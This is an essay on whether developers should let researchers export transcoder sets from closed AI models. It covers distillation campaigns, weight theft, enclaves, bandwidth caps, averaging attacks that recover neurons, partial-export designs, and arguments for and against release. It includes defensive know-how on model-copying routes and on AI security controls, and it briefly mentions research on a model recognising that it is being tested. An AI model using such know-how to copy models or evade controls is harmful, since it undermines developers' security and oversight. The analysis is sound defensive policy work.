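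Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese AI companies had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during one of these campaigns, the company responsible redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported in September that the biggest campaign, attributed to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 150 billion tokens, or 50 times what several of the published attention conversions used.

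Distillation produces a complete working model, while someone with a set of transcoders still has to find or train attention layers. So if a model is available to the public, exporting its transcoders probably adds little to what a determined copier could already get through distillation.

This argument is weaker for a model with restricted access. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Exported transcoders might be the only part of such a model that outsiders could get. Distillation may also be getting harder. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new defences have cut the amount of data harvested by 90% to 99%. All these figures come from Anthropic's own monitoring, so they exclude any campaigns it failed to detect.

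### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, including attention, with no loss of quality, and so has no use for transcoders. Strict rules on transcoders therefore protect a developer's capabilities only if the weights are also well guarded.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes very strong protection for model weights. Developers keep the weights in enclaves (networks cut off from the outside), where they also do all work that needs direct access to the weights, including interpretability. A cap on outgoing bandwidth slows attempts to copy the weights out, and larger transfers have to go on encrypted physical media.

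Exported transcoders won't have that protection. They will probably sit on a university's servers, and the developer should assume that a capable attacker could steal them. An agreement limiting the files to one research group reduces the number of people who have them, but it doesn't keep them secret from a foreign intelligence service.

### What a reviewer can change

Rather than simply accepting or refusing a request, the developer can ask for a different export.

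Withholding the transcoders for some layers does much more damage to a copy of the model than to research on the remaining layers, because the recipient would have to train new MLPs for the gaps without activations to train them on. In CLIP, replacing the early layers did the most harm, so withholding the early transcoders is probably the best way to prevent a working copy. But neuron features are most common in later layers, so a developer who cares more about protecting the weights should withhold the later ones.

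**Width and reconstruction error.** A narrower set usually has a higher reconstruction error and matches fewer neurons. Asking for one is a poor tradeoff because reconstruction error hinders researchers as much as copiers. Researchers get graphs with more error nodes and lose the rare features that may interest them most. Removing the features that match neurons is no better, because the remaining features would reproduce very little of the layer's computation. In one layer of Gemma 3 27B, the features that match neurons account for 83% of all feature activations.

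Per-layer transcoders are better suited to partial export than a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), because each one works without the others. In a CLT, features that read at layer 1 help reconstruct the MLP output of every later layer. Withholding those features damages the whole set, but including them in the export releases part of the replacement for every layer.

Of the other components that might be exported with the set, substitutes for attention matter most, because they supply the main thing a copy lacks. The embeddings and output matrix matter less, and the developer may not be able to keep them secret. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier research on recovering embedding layers and other parameters from models that outsiders can probe. The developer should export error terms only for a few published prompts.

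**Earlier exports.** Two requests that are harmless separately may be harmful together. One team might export the first half of the layers and another team the second half. Several sets for the same layers are also a problem, because averaging can remove some of the error in each copied neuron. If *n* features each have a cosine similarity of *c* with the same neuron, and their errors are unrelated, the average of the *n* vectors has a similarity of

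c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/n)

With *c* = 0.7, two features give 0.81, four give 0.89 and ten give 0.95. The true gain would be smaller, because real errors are probably related: the same causes distort a neuron in a particular way in every training run. Nobody appears to have measured this gain. Yang and colleagues suggest a stricter version of their weight-recovery test, in which the attacker gets several releases of the same model. A developer could apply the same idea by recording everything exported from a model and testing each newly requested export together with the earlier ones.

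Waiting reduces the risk of an export without changing the file, because open models keep improving and the exported copy can't. A set that would put outsiders three months ahead of open models today should give them no lead in about three months. The delay takes some time from researchers, but most questions about how a model works will still be interesting a few months later.

### A partial export

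Suppose a closed model has the dimensions of Gemma 3 27B, and researchers have trained a per-layer set with 262,144 features in each of the 62 layers, or about 16 million in all. In their paper, they use 3,000 of those features to explain how the model recognises that it is being tested. They ask to export the full set, which would take up 350 gigabytes.

The developer might instead approve the following:

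- the vectors, thresholds and descriptions of the 3,000 features, which take up about 65 megabytes
- the same for a random 1% of features in each layer, which take up about 3.5 gigabytes
- the attribution graphs for the prompts in the paper
- access to the full set inside the secure environment for other approved groups, who could run new prompts and take away the resulting feature activations

Other researchers could then check how the 3,000 features connect to one another and look for similar features in open models. The random sample would help them judge whether the features in the paper are unusually easy to interpret. If the paper's descriptions are accurate for 90% of the chosen features but only 40% of the random ones, readers should be careful about generalising from it. To test a description on new text, the other researchers would have to run the model in the secure environment.

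These files couldn't act as a replacement model. If 100 features in a layer are normally active at a token, the random sample contains about one of them. The sample also wouldn't disclose many neurons. In the layer of Gemma 3 27B that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured, 37% of the features were neuron features, so a sample of 2,621 would include about 970. Even if each matched a different neuron, they would cover less than 5% of the layer's neurons.

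The main loss is that nobody outside the environment could search the full set for what the original researchers missed. If the model recognises tests partly through a feature that isn't in the paper, only a group with access is likely to find it.

The developer should also check which 3,000 features it is releasing. Features for recognising tests seem fairly safe, but a similar file of features for designing viruses might be sensitive even though it is tiny.

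### What existing rules and pilots allow out

Most pilots of secure access have let only test results leave. Tinfoil (2026), which supplied the platform for the GLM-5.1 pilot, describes the general principle that the auditor takes away only the results of a computation both sides agreed to. The Gemini pilot followed the same principle. Its evaluators were the auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that built the software. An earlier pilot, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, involved staff from Anthropic and the UK institute, but they tested an open-source model instead of Claude.

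None of these pilots involved deciding whether to export a trained network that imitates part of the model. Data protection offers a closer precedent. Hospitals and statistics offices often let researchers work on confidential records in a secure environment, where staff check every result before it leaves. A trained model is hard to check because it may have memorised some of the records. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes the GRAIMATTER recommendations, under which staff also check trained models before release.

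The same field uses a framework called the Five Safes, which assesses the project, people, data, setting and outputs separately and then judges them together. Under this framework, a transcoder file too risky to publish might still be acceptable to share with a vetted group that has agreed to keep it on a secure server. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes something similar for whole models, letting only credentialed researchers download a powerful model that has clear scientific benefits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "clean teams", whose members can see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions. A developer worried about rivals could require the recipients of an export to work this way.

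### Why a size limit gives the wrong answer

Limiting how much data can leave a model's environment is a sensible defence against theft. If a model the size of Gemma 3 27B takes up 54 gigabytes and only one gigabyte can leave each day, copying all the weights would take almost two months, which would give the developer time to notice.

The same limit is a poor way to judge an export the developer knows about. Under that limit, the larger Gemma 3 27B set would take almost a year to transfer and the smaller one about 22 days, although both cover every layer. Most of the difference is extra features, many of which may contain little information about the original model. A reviewer who judged by size would rate the larger set as several times riskier to export than the model's weights.

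Some small files reveal a lot about a model. The exact MLP weights of one Gemma 3 27B layer take up about 0.7 gigabytes, so they could be exported in a day. In a mixture-of-experts model, a full set of transcoders can be much smaller than the MLP layers it imitates. Researchers can also shrink any set by storing each number less precisely, without making it much less useful to someone copying the model.

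The controlled exit proposed in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* would limit how much information about the model can leave. The tools to measure that don't exist yet, so for now the developer can use file size to decide which requests need a close look, then check what the file contains and what the replacement can do.

### The transcoders that Anthropic kept

The full sets researchers have published are for open models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Releasing those transcoders created little new risk, because anyone could already download the MLP layers they approximate.

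Anthropic described its CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku in detail, but it hasn't released the CLT and doesn't appear to have said why. Ameisen and colleagues did publish examples of its features and graphs.

Haiku dates from 2024, so a degraded copy of it would be far below the break-even point, and its capabilities are no longer a good reason to withhold the CLT. Anthropic could have other reasons, because the files would disclose Haiku's dimensions and the approximate directions of many of its neurons, and might reveal something about any newer models that share parts of its design or training.

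### The case for treating a set like weights

The strictest policy would give a full set the same protection as the weights it imitates. The best argument for it is that a developer can't undo a release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. When a 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company went back to an earlier version. It couldn't have done the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month. Exported transcoders would be just as hard to recall, and nobody could monitor how people use them.

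Attacks, on the other hand, can improve after the release. The lack of published attempts to recover weights from transcoders may only mean that few people have tried. Methods for replacing attention have improved quickly, and the developer of a very capable model has to consider what someone could do with the files in several years. Open models will probably have overtaken the copy by then, but the weights might still be a trade secret.

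A simple rule is also easier to follow. A company that judges each export by its layers, width and neuron matches will sometimes make mistakes, and researchers will pressure it to approve borderline requests.

### The case for release

People who favour release think that refusing it loses more in scrutiny than it gains in security. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* says that access to a model's internals can reveal dangerous capabilities that ordinary testing misses. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, says that developers' concerns about privacy, security and intellectual property limit many safety projects to a model's inputs and outputs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns should not hinder safety-critical evaluation.

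These are mainly arguments for giving researchers access, which a developer can do without exporting the transcoders. Researchers can trace features and test interventions inside the secure environment, so refusing an export reduces scrutiny much less than refusing access would.

The stronger argument for export is that it makes researchers independent of the developer. As long as the full set stays with the developer, the developer decides who can check a published finding. It could withdraw access after an embarrassing result, or shut down the environment when it retires the model. Researchers who have the files can keep working whatever the developer thinks of their conclusions. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose release let independent groups study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

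An export is useful to independent researchers because nobody can take it back, and it is risky for the same reason. A developer could reduce this conflict by making two commitments before the research starts. It could place the full set with a trusted third party, such as a government institute, which would decide who can use it. It could also agree to publish the set once open models clearly beat the replacement on agreed benchmarks, provided that tests for weight recovery have found nothing serious. Researchers would then know that they will eventually get the files, and the developer would not have to give up a lead it still has.
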